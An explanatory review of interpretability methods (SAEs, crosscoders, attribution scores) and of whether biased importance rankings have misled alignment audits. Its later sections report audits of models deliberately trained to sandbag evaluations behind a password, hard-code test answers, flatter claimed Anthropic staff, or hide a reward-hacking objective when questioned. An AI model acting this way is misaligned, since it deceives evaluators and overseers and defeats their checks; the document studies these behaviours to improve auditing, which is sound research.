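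Wider dictionaries have a similar drawback in image models. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched latents to human-labelled attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. They then changed one attribute at a time in synthetic images and checked whether the matched latents responded. Latents in wider dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. A latent can therefore correlate well with a label without tracking the attribute itself.

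*Matryoshka SAEs* address absorption by training several nested dictionary sizes at once. For example, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 128 and the "short" latent isn't, failing to fire on "short" worsens the smallest dictionary's reconstruction, so training discourages it. But the smallest dictionary is very narrow, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

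The two errors push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to it, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each dictionary size $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\big(\|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\big),$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the errors almost cancel. When the three specific concepts occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs that contained the general one, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest and slight hedging of the commonest.

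On Gemma-2-2b, the researchers used five nested dictionary sizes and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard matryoshka SAE on probing, feature splitting and Targeted Probe Perturbation. Scores on Spurious Correlation Removal were instead better with higher weights on the small dictionaries, which the researchers couldn't explain. Chanin's 2026 audit of benchmarks later found Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal badly unreliable, so the probing result is better evidence.

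Researchers still lack a simple way to tell how much absorption a real dictionary contains. *HiPACE* (2026) tested a proxy on 50 families of related words in Pythia-160m. The preregistered criterion for success was a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. An external replication also failed, and hedging didn't explain the failure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids the difficulty by generating artificial activations from known features, whose correlations and hierarchies researchers can set.

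### False novelties in a comparison of two models

An auditor often wants to know what fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a product, has added. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on the activations of the base and fine-tuned models together. Each latent $j$ has a single activity $z_j$ but a separate direction for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is near zero, the latent appears unique to the fine-tuned model, and an auditor might read it as a concept that fine-tuning introduced.

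Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these latents represent concepts that both models have. They traced the error to the original sparsity penalty, known as L1:

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

This penalty can produce false novelties in two ways. In *complete shrinkage*, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty reduces its base direction to zero. If a concept has strength $a$ in one model and the loss is squared error plus the penalty, the best reconstructed strength is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. For example, with $\lambda = 0.2$, a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.9, and a strength of 0.1 in the base model becomes 0.

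In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two latents, one for each model. If both directions have length 1, a shared latent with activity $z$ adds a penalty of $\lambda z(1+1)$ to the loss. Two separate latents add the same penalty, $\lambda z(1+0) + \lambda z(0+1)$, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so using a shared latent does not lower the loss.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took the fine-tuned direction of each supposedly new latent and calculated the strength at which it best explains each model's activations. A ratio of base strength to fine-tuned strength near 0 means the concept is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio exceeds 0.6. The table compares the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch of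 text and switches off the rest.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
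| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK avoids both errors because it doesn't penalise length and because two active latents count twice as much as one towards its fixed total. Its shorter lists don't mean it finds fewer new concepts. Among the 3,176 latents that looked newest in each Gemma chat crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 301 from BatchTopK with a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 from L1.

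The difference also affects behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the apparently new latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. At the start of responses, the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked newest closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half that looked newest did no better than the other half. Neither version can show whether fine-tuning created a concept or the model now uses an old one in new contexts.

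### The opposite error

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models is favored over a unique latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. A small change from fine-tuning can therefore be left out of the dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also found that the standard training objective overestimates what two models share when their activations differ substantially.

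Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In a toy comparison with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, their method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a concept is worse than a false positive. Comparing Llama with Qwen, a Chinese model, they found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and several Qwen latents for pro-China narratives. The standard crosscoder found only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

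Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for narrow fine-tuning, which may change only one belief or habit. They add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and let only the non-shared latents reduce it. They tested the method on ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they took the three latents that looked most specific to fine-tuning and checked whether adding or subtracting their directions changed the model's behaviour. Every model had at least one latent that worked, while standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in only four or five models.

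The evidence that the method avoids false alarms is weaker. Kassem and colleagues report false-positive rates of 0% for their method and 60% for BatchTopK, but these rates count the models in which a method found no working latent, so they measure missed behaviours. In most of the ten models, only the first of the three latents had an effect, so an auditor who took all three as findings would often be wrong about two. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama, and the latents' relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This test is easy to pass because identical models have no difference for the new loss term to explain. Comparing two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds would be a harder test.

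## When does a large number pass for a large influence?

A score can be large because of the units in which a model happens to store a feature. It can also be large for a feature that later parts of the model rescale, cancel or ignore.

Suppose a taxi firm predicts fares with a linear regression in which each metre adds 0.0015 euros. If an analyst records distance in kilometres instead, the weight on distance becomes 1.5 and every prediction stays the same. Distance could therefore move from last place to first in a ranking of variables by the size of their weights.

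A penalty on the size of the weights makes the predictions depend on the units too. With one variable and a penalty of $\lambda\beta^2$ added to the mean squared error, the fitted weight is

$$\hat\beta = \beta\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight without the penalty and $s^2$ is the variance of distance. If distances have a standard deviation of 1 kilometre and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty halves the weight per kilometre, from 1.5 to 0.75. In metres, the variance is 1,000,000, so the same penalty lowers the weight by only one part in a million. Analysts usually avoid this by giving every variable a standard deviation of 1 before fitting.

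Decision trees don't need this step, because they use only the order of the values. Permutation importance, $2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$, also doesn't change if the predictions stay the same, since a weight 1,000 times larger makes $\beta^2$ a million times larger, which cancels a variance a million times smaller.

### Rescaling a latent

The activity of an SAE latent has no natural unit either. Multiply the latent's encoder weights $w$ and bias $b$ by a positive number $c$, and divide its decoder direction $d$ by $c$. The latent then adds exactly the same vector to the reconstruction:

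$$\text{ReLU}\big(c(w\cdot h+b)\big)\,\frac{d}{c} = \text{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b)\,d.$$

The activation $z$ is now $c$ times larger. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output $m$ with respect to the reconstructed activation. The gradient with respect to the latent is $d\cdot g$, which is now $c$ times smaller, so activation × gradient, $z(d\cdot g)$, stays the same.

Researchers make this change in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) rescales its SAEs' decoder directions to length 1 after training and scales the encoder to compensate. The decoder also needs some restriction during training. Otherwise, as *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) points out, training could make a penalty on activations arbitrarily small by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions, without making the SAE any sparser. Fixing the length of every decoder direction also means that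 a penalty on the SAE's weights affects only the encoder, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) notes.

If the latents' decoder directions differ in length, an auditor can multiply each latent's activation by the length of its direction to get the size of its *write*, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. In the table, this correction reverses the ranking of two latents. Counting only the part of each write that affects the output, as in the last two columns, reverses the ranking again.

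| Latent | Activation | Decoder length | Size of write | Effect per unit written | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Minder and colleagues build the length correction into their BatchTopK crosscoder, which selects latents by activation multiplied by the sum of the two decoder lengths. The correction changes nothing for an SAE whose decoder directions all have length 1, because ranking its latents by activation size, as the SAE tool in AuditBench does, already ranks them by the size of their writes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, advise researchers to record how they normalised the decoder when they compare SAEs, because without a common normalisation, raising a latent's activation by 1 is a different intervention in each dictionary.

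### Large writes that change little

The effect of a write depends on how later layers use its direction. To measure it, a researcher can subtract $z_j d_j$ from the model's activation and run the remaining layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction, because this also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the reconstruction alone lowers the output by 0.5, a latent with a true effect of 0.02 would appear to have an effect of about 0.52, and so would thousands of other latents.

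Even a component's direct contribution to the output can be a poor guide to its influence. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward is $r = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the final activation. Since $h$ is the sum of the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks, each block's direct contribution to the reward is the product of $w$ and its output. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of activation patching in two models of 8 billion parameters. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so the direct contributions did not help predict the effects of patching.

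Nadaf suggests normalisation, attention and redundant components as explanations. A block can also affect the reward through later blocks, and its direct contribution doesn't include that effect. The second model is weaker evidence because it combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, while the analysis uses one average direction for $w$.

A latent can also match a concept's direction almost perfectly but never activate for it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model with 32 known features in eight dimensions, 22 of which the model represented well. In the better SAE, each of the 22 features had a latent whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. Two of these latents had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 but never activated in 500 examples containing the matched feature, so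 ablating them did nothing. Each of the two features pointed almost exactly opposite to another feature, and the latent shared by the pair activated only for the other one. Pushing the activation backwards along the latent's direction still produced the missing feature, so an auditor could use the latent to create the behaviour but not to detect it.

### Shrinkage

The L1 sparsity penalty makes activations too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE can lower its training loss by shrinking its activations, even though this makes reconstruction slightly worse. As in the crosscoders, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each activation when the directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

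Subtracting the same amount from every active latent preserves their order on a single input, but it can change their order on average. Suppose latent A should have an activation of 0.3 on 40% of inputs, and latent B an activation of 1 on 10% of inputs. Their averages over all inputs are 0.12 and 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.2$, each activation falls by 0.1, to 0.2 and 0.9, and the averages fall to 0.08 and 0.09. B overtakes A because the penalty removes a third of A's total activation but only a tenth of B's.

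*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a test for shrinkage. The researcher fixes the decoder and the set of active latents, then searches for the activations that give the best reconstruction. When Bal applied the test to the toy model, the best activations were 22.5% higher on average than those from an L1-trained SAE, and using them cut the reconstruction error by 91%. For a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active and has no L1 penalty, the average changed by −0.05%. Bal warns against ranking latents by magnitude in an L1 dictionary. The 22.5% applies to one toy model and one penalty strength, so it isn't a correction factor for other SAEs.

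Refitting can also improve a ranking. Decoder length did not identify the influential latents in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. But when they ranked the same latents by refitted strengths, the top half did nearly as well at the start of responses as the top half from BatchTopK. *Gated SAEs* instead prevent most of the shrinkage during training. They separate the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength, and apply the penalty mainly to the decision.

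The same L1 penalty has different effects in different layers. If $\lambda/2 = 0.1$, a concept of strength 1 loses 10% of its activation and a concept of strength 100 loses 0.1%. The penalty on taxi fares likewise depended on whether distance was measured in metres or kilometres. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* identifies this problem and proposes normalising the activations first. Normalising them made the number of active latents depend much less on the size of the model's activations.

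### Numbers that grow with depth

Each block in a typical language model adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that the length of this total often grows by several orders of magnitude between the first and last layers. A ranking by raw size therefore favours features from late layers.

Most models rescale the total before each block reads it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the usual formulas, in which $n$ is the number of entries in $h$ and $F$ is the block:

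$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h + F\big(\text{RMSNorm}(h)\big).$$

Multiplying $h$ by 100 doesn't change what the block reads or what it adds, but it makes the addition 100 times smaller relative to the total. An output of length 5, perpendicular to a total of length 10, turns the total by 27 degrees. If the total has length 1,000, the same output turns it by 0.3 degrees. Later blocks read only the direction of the total, so the second change would barely affect them.

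*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that late layers need much larger outputs than early layers to have the same effect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half, except for the last few, change the residual stream much less relative to its length than earlier layers do. Dividing the size of a layer's output by the length of the residual stream makes layers easier to compare. Fine-tuning can also change the scale of activations. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which made even shared latents look somewhat more specific to chat.

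Earlier work cited by Srivastava and Kanan found a few activations more than 3,000 times the mean. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), these *massive activations* occur in a few positions of the activation vector and on only a few tokens, often the first token or others with little semantic importance. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on 999 tokens and 3,000 on one more, that one token raises its average from 1 to about 4.

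Sun and colleagues traced the massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks. One or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In the blocks between, normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors. For example, if one of a token's 4,096 values is 3,000 and the rest are 1, normalisation changes the large value to about 64 and the others to about 0.02. The large value is thus nearly the same whatever the prompt, so it does little to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

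A model may still need its massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that these activations act like built-in constants, which can help attention heads focus on certain tokens. They suppressed the activations by changing the architecture, without making language modelling worse, but this doesn't show that an existing model would work as well if an auditor deleted its massive activations.

Normalisation also affects gradients. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the output is the first number divided by the vector's length, which is $3/5 = 0.6$.

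| Score | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Activation × gradient, with the length treated as constant | 0.60 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0.60 | −0.40 |

The activation × gradient scores add up to zero. This is true for any output that depends only on the activation's direction, because scaling the whole vector up slightly doesn't change the output. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* applies a rule to language models that treats the vector's length as constant. Here, that rule attributes the whole output to the first number. But it misses the second number's real influence, which is to lower the output by making the vector longer.

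### When gradients mislead

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while ablation and patching usually make large ones. This difference can lead to a failure called *saturation*, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates with the function $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so activation × gradient is also zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

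The function doesn't have to be completely flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Integrated gradients recovers the full change:

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1-e^{-5} \approx 0.993.$$

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested small networks with known mechanisms and also found that integrated gradients was much more resistant to saturation than activation × gradient.

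Saturation matters for audits because patching every component separately is often too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. If $a$ is the activation on the other prompt, the estimated change in the output from patching component $c$ is

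$$(a-h_c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_c}.$$

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways this estimate can miss an important component. The first is saturation in attention, where a head may already give nearly all its weight to one token. They correct this by recalculating the attention weights after the patch and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The second is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the total estimate is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which is ten times too small. To reduce these errors, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

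Gradients can also overstate an effect when the function is steep at the current activation but flattens before the patched value. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates of patching effects with the true effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large on average.

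Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. Kramár and colleagues recommend actually patching the top-ranked components, which exposes false positives. To look for components the estimate missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to set a statistical upper bound on any missed effect.

Newer methods learn the ranking directly. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each component so that patching everything outside the top $k$ preserves the model's behaviour, for many values of $k$. They prove that the first training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, and further training improves on it. The method significantly outperformed activation × gradient and integrated gradients at finding circuits on a standard benchmark. The benchmark evaluates rankings in much the same way as the method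 trains them, so the result is stronger evidence that the method finds small working circuits than that it measures each component's separate influence.

### Where to put zero

Activation × gradient scores depend on where a feature's scale puts zero, though not on the size of its unit. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for each degree Celsius. At 20°C, the temperature's score is $20 \times 0.1 = 2$. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 degrees and the gradient is $0.1/1.8$, so the score is about 3.8. The Fahrenheit score is larger because it compares the temperature with 0°F, which is about −18°C, instead of with 0°C.

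Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit by requiring a baseline. For the flat-topped function above, an input of 2 scores 1 against a baseline of 0, and 0 against a baseline of 1. Both scores are correct, since each measures the change in output from its own baseline. A feature whose value equals the baseline always scores zero, as in the pressure recordings.

Performance tests may not show which baseline is best. A common test removes the highest-scoring features first and measures how fast the output falls, but the tester has to choose what to replace them with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists strong dependence on the baseline as one weakness of such tests. For internal components, Arora and colleagues use the activation on a second prompt as the baseline. An auditor can then choose a second prompt that differs from the first only in the property of interest, such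 as whether the user appears to be testing the model.

### Noisy gradients in an average

Averaging gradients over many texts can let a few unusual positions dominate the result. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, shows which words an internal activation makes the model more likely to produce. It replaces all the later layers with a single matrix, and the model's output layer then turns the matrix's output into a ranked list of tokens. The matrix is an average of Jacobians that gives all token positions equal weight. Each Jacobian is a table of the gradients of every final activation with respect to every activation at the chosen layer.

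Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in the October *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt this average. For example, if one entry is 1 at 99 positions and −1,000 at another, its average is about −9, which has the wrong sign for 99% of positions. Their *J++ lens* groups similar activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and uses learned weights to combine the Jacobians into what is still one matrix per layer. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts.

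In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens was more reliable than the J-lens at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Besides reweighting, the J++ lens filters out spurious tokens and includes the changes from the R-lens, such as treating the length in normalisation as constant, so a comparison with the J-lens can't isolate the benefit of reweighting.

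The R-lens changes helped on their own. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In a test on 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate answer reduced accuracy in nearly all the models more than removing the J-lens direction did. In the smallest models, however, the R-lens had no advantage in readout quality.

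### Which scores survive a change of units

In each column of the table, someone rewrites one feature and adjusts the rest of the model so that its outputs stay the same.

| Score | Unit changed by a factor $c$ | Zero point moved | Logarithm taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value or activation | Multiplied by $c$ | Changes | Changes |
| Regression weight or gradient | Divided by $c$ | Unchanged | Changes |
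| Activation × decoder length | Unchanged | Changes | Not applicable |
| Activation × gradient | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| Attribution patching | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, with the baseline converted too | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Zero ablation | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| Mean ablation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Activation patching, permutation importance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
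| Impurity importance, after retraining the tree | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An invariant score can still be wrong. A method that gave every feature a score of 5 would pass all three tests. Impurity importance also passes them, but it ranks passenger IDs above ticket class. Activation × gradient gives the saturated input a score of zero whatever unit the input is measured in.

Gradient methods also have *implementation invariance*, which means they give each input the same score in any two networks that compute the same function. This applies to inputs such as words but not to internal features, because rescaling a latent changes its gradient without changing the function.

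Decoder length also depends on a choice of units, because it counts every position in the activation vector equally. After normalisation, models usually multiply each position by a learned *gain* before the next block reads it. If two positions have gains of 0.1 and 2, equal-sized writes to them will differ twentyfold by the time they reach the block. Srivastava and Kanan found that about 99% of the gains in Llama 2 7B follow the same trend across layers, so the problem may be confined to the few positions that don't. An auditor can check by applying the gains to each decoder direction before measuring its length.

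## Have biased importance scores misled an alignment audit?

Researchers do not yet appear to have traced a wrong audit verdict to a biased importance ranking. To do so, they would have to run the same audit twice, changing only the score that sorts the features, and get a different verdict. In most of the existing evidence, auditors used a score with a known bias but didn't test whether the bias affected the result. Analogies to other models are even weaker evidence. A random forest can rank passenger IDs above ticket class, but we can infer little from this alone about whether a list of latents misled anyone.

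Audits of models with planted behaviours are the best place to look for such errors, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic's investigations of real misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey puts it. Nobody knows the right answer in advance in those cases, so a misleading score could go unnoticed.

### How the SAE tool performed in AuditBench

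Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their investigator and ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how some additional tools changed that rate.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, without a chat format | 58.0% |
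| The target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The investigator's side writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second model generated many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

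The SAE tool provided little benefit on any type of target. As a group, the five tools that read or changed the target's internals helped most when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On those targets, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training, which explicitly penalised confessions, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

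These results are compatible with a harmful ranking bias but don't establish one. The SAE tool selects information in six steps, and each could hide the relevant latent.

| Step | What it could hide |
|---|---|
| Use an SAE and labels made for the original Llama 3.3 70B | A concept that the further training introduced or altered |
| Run 50 fixed prompts | A behaviour that needs a context missing from the prompts, such as special treatment of Anthropic researchers |
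| Read layer 50 only | Information that is easier to read at another layer |
| Keep the 50 most active latents at each token | A weakly active latent with a large effect |
| Discard latents with low-level or syntactic labels | A behaviour that consists of unusual formatting, such as messages hidden in character codes |
| Discard tokens whose latents lack a common theme | A relevant latent that is active among unrelated ones |

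Only the fourth step ranks latents by activation size, which can be a poor guide to influence. The last step could add another bias. McCann found that many latents have nearly the same label, so a token with ten latents for plural nouns may look more coherent than a token with a single latent for deception. Sheshadri and colleagues tried eleven thresholds for coherence and chose the one that gave the most informative output on 12 target models. Sorting the latents another way and comparing the results could show whether activation size caused any of the misses, but they don't report trying this.

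The fixed prompts offer a simpler explanation for at least one miss. One target gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped the investigator find this. The SAE tool accepts no input, so the investigator couldn't run it on a message from an Anthropic researcher, and no method of sorting can bring up a latent that never becomes active. The investigator did much better when the target wrote the user's messages. The target invented users with Anthropic jobs, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

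### One hit, one miss and some false leads

The SAE tool clearly helped with one target, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this bias in eight of 16 runs with the tool, but in only one of 16 with ordinary chat. After seeing latents related to AI governance and criticism of government systems, the investigator asked about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. Ranking latents by activation size can therefore be useful, even though it is an imperfect measure of influence.

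Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so its results call for some caution. If the tool made no difference, a gain at least this large would occur in about 0.8% of comparisons. Across the benchmark's 56 target models, a useless tool would have up to a one-in-three chance of producing at least one such gain. This model was also among the 12 used to choose the coherence threshold. The investigator's use of relevant latents makes coincidence less likely, but the eight successes probably overstate how well the tool would do on a new model. Three other tools found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

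Another audit failed to catch a target that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool showed the investigator a relevant latent, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. The ranking worked well enough here, and the audit failed because the investigator didn't form the right hypothesis from the latent.

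Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between finding evidence and using it the *tool-to-agent gap*. In one of their tests, for example, they gave a second model the true behaviour and asked whether each tool's output was strong evidence for it. Recognising evidence is much easier for a model that already knows the behaviour than for an investigator that has to guess it. A tool can therefore do well in such a test and still not help in an audit, even if its ranking is sound.

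Some tools also produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator spent time pursuing these admissions. On the easiest group of targets, this lowered its success rate to 11 percentage points below its rate with ordinary chat. However, steering isn't an importance score. Like ablation, it puts the network in an artificial state, which may have produced the false confessions. This explanation rests on the analogy with ablation, and nobody tested it.

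A model can also have unwanted behaviours besides the planted one, and the benchmark counts reports of them as wrong. In the first version of AuditBench, a data error taught some models to write an imaginary reply from the user after their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found this fault in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confessing. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator who accurately reported the imaginary replies would have been marked wrong. The corrected models may still have unwanted habits inherited from Llama, so a guess that the benchmark marks as wrong isn't necessarily a false alarm.

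### A deception probe that responded to double negatives

The closest thing to a demonstrated error involves a different kind of score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, which is when a model conceals its true abilities during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models.

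The blue team used linear probes trained to detect deception. The probes correctly signalled deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, and they were significantly more effective than reading transcripts or trying different prompts. However, the probes also signalled deception in benign models because of habits such as using double negatives.

A probe can make this mistake if deception is correlated with something else in its training examples. Suppose the deceptive examples contained more negations, so the probe learned to add 3 to its raw score for heavy use of them. If an ordinary honest answer scores −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability of deception, an honest answer full of double negatives would score 1, or 73%. Running the probe on a model known to be honest, after making it use double negatives just as heavily, would expose the error.

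This bias isn't evidence of a biased ranking, because the probe gave one score to each activation and didn't sort a list of features. Its effect on the verdict is unclear. The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. Taylor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the team's relying too much on transcripts and prompting. The odd habits made that evidence misleading too. The blue team also had trouble validating its probe results and deciding how far to trust them.

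The blue team then had a further 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but its total was still only two out of five. A single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but sometimes improved a benign model too.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They call the results promising but not strong evidence that SAEs would have let the blue team win. An analyst who knows the answer can search a large dictionary for latents that fit it. Some will fit by chance, and a few of their labels will probably sound relevant. A blinded auditor has to decide which of those labels matter before learning which models are sandbagging.

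### A case where SAEs helped

The best-known example of such tools helping an audit is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it, and to conceal that objective when questioned. Four teams of human auditors investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. Taylor and colleagues cite the experiment as one of several in which SAEs helped reveal undesired traits.

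Three successes out of four show that auditors can reach the right answer with tools that have known biases. We can't infer from them how accurate the tools' rankings were, because a team needs only one good clue among many irrelevant latents if it can test the clue in some other way. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers can't give the same team a differently sorted list and compare the results.

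A tool's success also depends on how the hidden behaviour was trained into the model. In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest combination, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool's success on one deliberately misaligned model is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on another. Behaviours that arise by accident during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network, and could be harder to find than those produced by either combination.

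### Choosing neurons by what they write

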